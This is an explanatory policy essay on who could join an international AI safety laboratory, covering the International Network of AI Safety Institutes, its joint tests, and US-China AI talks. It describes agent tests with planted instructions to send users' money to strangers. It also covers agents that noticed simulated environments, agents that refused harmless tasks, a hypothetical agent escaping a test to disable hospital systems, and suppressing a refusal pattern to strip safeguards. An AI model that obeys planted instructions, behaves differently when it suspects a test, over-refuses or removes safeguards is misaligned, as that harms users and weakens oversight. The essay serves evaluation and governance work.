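States that already trust each other with secrets can start a joint project quickly. Ho and colleagues expected the US and British governments to help start the AI Safety Project, and CFG wanted Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders of its proposed European laboratory. The US, Britain, Canada and Australia already share secret intelligence, so a laboratory could adopt their procedures for vetting staff and handling classified material.

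However, the group might never expand, or it might expand on terms that outsiders dislike. The founders would choose the site, the voting rule and the research agenda, and a state that joined ten years later would have to accept those choices. China would have a particular reason to stay out of a laboratory whose leading member restricts China's access to advanced chips.

A narrow membership is a smaller handicap for research on safety methods than for judging particular models. If the laboratory published a method for training models to admit their mistakes, a Chinese company could try the method and keep it if it worked, whoever had paid for the research. But if the laboratory announced that a Chinese model could help people make biological weapons, and withheld the evidence because it was dangerous, the Chinese government would have little reason to believe the claim.

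### Every state

People almost everywhere use the same few AI models, but most of them live in countries with no influence over the developers. An open institute would give those countries a say. It would also find more problems, because a safeguard that works in English can fail in Kiswahili, and researchers know which kinds of fraud are common where they live.

Broad membership would make security difficult. A laboratory with nearly 200 member states could hardly vet everyone who might see an unreleased model, and the developers' home countries would consider some of the member governments hostile. The laboratory could avoid most of this problem by working on open-weight models, but it would then learn little about the newest closed ones.

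Membership also does not guarantee a real part in the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. It distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from control of the computing power, data, money and model access the evaluation needs. In these projects, African researchers who had designed the work but depended on others for these resources were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, and twelve projects are too few for a statistical conclusion.

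One of the cases suggests that a lack of equipment is not always the obstacle. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a Spanish-led study of AI in fetal ultrasound. The study needed only one consumer graphics card, yet the African institutions neither designed the evaluation nor analysed the results. The team behind SAfriSenti, a South African project, had no outside funding and used its own hardware and some rented computing time, but it kept control of its design, data and publication. Adan and colleagues want participants in joint tests to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. An open institute could write both requirements into its rules, and they might matter more to a small member than an equal vote of the kind CERN gives its members.

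### The United States and China

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and each country is reluctant to slow down because it fears falling behind the other. A laboratory that both governments trusted could therefore do more to ease the race than one with a hundred member states that included neither country.

Rival states have shared safety technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent nuclear weapons from being detonated without authorisation. Both sides gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. American and Chinese scientists also work together on AI today. In 2017 China overtook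 Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most American safety research has no foreign co-author.

A joint laboratory would require much more trust than a joint paper. Each government would suspect the other's staff of spying, possibly with good reason. A diplomatic quarrel could also close the laboratory, whereas an organisation with many members can survive losing one. The two countries can belong to the same large project, as they do with ITER, but neither expects fusion research to give its rival a military advantage within a few years.

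### What rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks to a state that does safety research with a rival. The research might make everyone's AI more capable, help the rival more than the state itself, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues also compare four areas in which states might cooperate. They think rivals could work together more easily on verification methods and common protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

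That ranking is awkward for a joint laboratory, which would consist largely of shared infrastructure and spend much of its time on evaluations. A cluster of chips bought for safety experiments can also train a stronger or more harmful model. Bucknall and colleagues still think rivals might build such a cluster together, and suggest using it to test ways to verify how chips are used. They assess the risks of each area and leave the benefits to later research, so cooperation in a riskier area could still be worthwhile.

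Results within a single area can differ a great deal in what they would give away:

| Finding or tool | What a rival could gain from it |
|---|---|
| A way to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Almost nothing that improves a model, though inspectors might learn about a data centre's security |
| A common definition of an AI incident | Nothing |
| A test for bias or false statements | Little |
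| A test for help with biological weapons | Sensitive knowledge, and a measure of progress for anyone building such a model |
| Prompts that bring out a model's full ability | A more capable model, at once |
| A training method that makes models follow instructions | A more useful product, and possibly a more useful weapon |
| The internal pattern behind a model's refusals | A way to remove the safeguards of any model whose weights it holds |

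Tests for dangerous abilities are hard to share partly because testers want to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to improve its answers. One such discovery was that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Some developers later built this into their models' standing instructions. Sharing a technique like this with a rival helps the rival improve its own models.

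Other findings help people build less restricted models. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that many open-weight chat models refuse harmful requests through a single pattern in their internal activity. Anyone with the weights can suppress this pattern, and the model then mostly complies. Developers need to know that their safeguards are this fragile, but others can use the same finding to remove them.

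One argument for sharing is that a state also suffers when its rival's models are unsafe. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and disabled an American hospital's computers, the United States would wish Chinese developers had known more about containment. This argument is strongest for methods that, like the nuclear devices, prevent accidents and add little power. It is weaker for methods that make a model obey its operator more reliably, because the operator may be an army.

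A first laboratory shared by rival states could therefore develop only verification tools, such as tamper-evident seals for chips, without using frontier models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that neither side could easily hide a backdoor. Some risk would remain, because tools built into chips may require detailed knowledge of each country's hardware.

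### The International Network

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, six months after a statement of intent in Seoul. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most are American allies, so the Network is the closest thing to a trial of the first membership plan. It has not grown since the launch, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members.

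The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) calls the Network "a forum" and gives it four areas of work. Members plan to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, agree on good ways to test models, help each other interpret test results, and share information and tools with countries at all levels of development. The paragraph on each area contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has promised to share any particular result.

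At the launch, governments and charities announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as faked images and voices. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists the contributions. The United States offered $3.8 million through its aid agency, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The Knight Foundation, the AI Safety Fund and the Omidyar Network promised a combined $4.25 million. These amounts add up to the announced total only if the Korean and Australian money is counted for a single year.

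The donors followed a shared research agenda but did not create a common fund. Australia and South Korea, for instance, put their shares into their own national research programmes. The American share was also meant to support AI research and deployment in poorer countries generally. The Trump administration dismantled USAID, the American aid agency, in 2025.

### What the joint tests found

The Network has published three joint tests:

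| Test | Led by | Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invents facts missing from a given text | Small differences in method can change the results |
| February 2025, multilingual part | Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages | Safeguards are slightly weaker outside English |
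| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | AI agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and cybersecurity | Agents behaved safely less often than chatbots had in the previous test |

In the second test, the institutes translated about 700 prompts into nine languages besides English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An AI model and human annotators both marked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Some faults appeared mainly in particular languages. In Malay, Kiswahili and Mandarin, among others, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

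The third test gave AI agents simulated tools, such as email and bank transfers, and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but included a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large closed model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and a smaller open-weight model about 23 per cent.

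These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger, because agents were also marked as failing if they refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, if they could not use the tools. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Each result also comes from a single run, and the institutes were more interested in how to test agents than in the scores.

The findings about method are more useful. Two AI models marked the agents' work alongside human annotators, and their pass-or-fail verdicts differed from the humans' in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the marker and the language. One task required an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI markers classed it as harmless. Some agents noticed that the environment was simulated. One invented a false identity as instructed, then advised using such simulations responsibly.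 A laboratory that relied on automatic marking to save staff would get many results wrong, and it would also need more realistic tools.

The members had very unequal roles. Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, while other institutes translated prompts and marked answers. Kenya's role grew between the second and third tests, when it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran any model, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. The published records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

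The AI markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, and Kenya did not control the marking system, so the people best placed to notice these errors had little power to correct them. This supports the case for admitting a wide range of states and giving new members more to do than translation.

### What the Network lacks

An institute has its own staff, budget, computing power and legal personality, which lets it hire people, own equipment and sign contracts. The Network's mission statement provides for none of these. The Network could not sign an agreement with Anthropic for access to a model, and it has no money for large training experiments.

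The Network also cannot make a member take part. The United States was its first chair and helped lead the 2024 test, but did not join the July 2025 test. Adan and colleagues found no published test by the whole Network after that. Smaller groups have continued testing, and Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a test by the Korean and Singaporean institutes.

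The loose structure may also have helped the Network survive. A new American government that disliked talk of AI safety could skip a test and remain a member. It might have left altogether if a treaty had required yearly contributions.

In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the group's name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a closer focus on the science of testing, and says public trust will help people adopt AI. Research on correcting faults in models, which a CERN for AI safety would be expected to do, is now further from the Network's declared purpose.

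At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing a test, keeping results comparable, and bringing out a model's full ability. Bucknall and colleagues count the last of these among the skills that are sensitive to share with rivals. In an accompanying article, Canada's institute suggested as a compromise that evaluators explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold material such as test questions about biological weapons and tricks that defeat safeguards.

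### China's association and the American position

China does not belong to the Network. Its counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry, and represents them abroad. This gives foreign institutes a contact in China, but a joint laboratory would probably also need agreements with the individual members, because they have most of the researchers and equipment.

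The American government moved away from international safety projects in 2025. It refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, and in June it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the United Nations that September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI. His position does not strictly rule out an international research laboratory, since a laboratory would not control anyone's AI, but the administration gave no sign of wanting to pay for one.

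### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments moved closer in September 2026. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. They also agreed to hold talks, which the United States calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry described these as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round planned for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

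In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that before the two governments can use the channel, each would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to warn each other. He expects that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. The governments would probably need technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutes. These staff would be the beginnings of a joint safety service, but they would exchange warnings rather than do research. The experts interviewed did not expect talks on technological cooperation.

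On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a slightly wider agenda. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Exchanging only general procedures would fall under common protocols, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider easier for rivals. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Sharing actual tests for those weapons would require far more trust than exchanging general procedures.

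Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this needs confirmation because other accounts describe something narrower. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and no autonomous AI in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). That would extend the two countries' November 2024 agreement to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November.

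The US and China remained rivals over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A joint laboratory might need an exemption from such rules if its Chinese researchers used an American data centre from China.

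### Official proposals

It is unclear whether any government has formally proposed a jointly financed safety laboratory at the United Nations or an AI summit. The best-known official initiatives have other purposes. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, to promote shared development and common rules. In August the UN General Assembly created a regular dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess existing research on AI.

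China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while the United States has so far preferred to deal with China directly. China would therefore start out sympathetic to an open institute under the UN, and the United States would probably oppose it. Without American support, the institute would struggle to obtain models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and would have to begin with open-weight ones.
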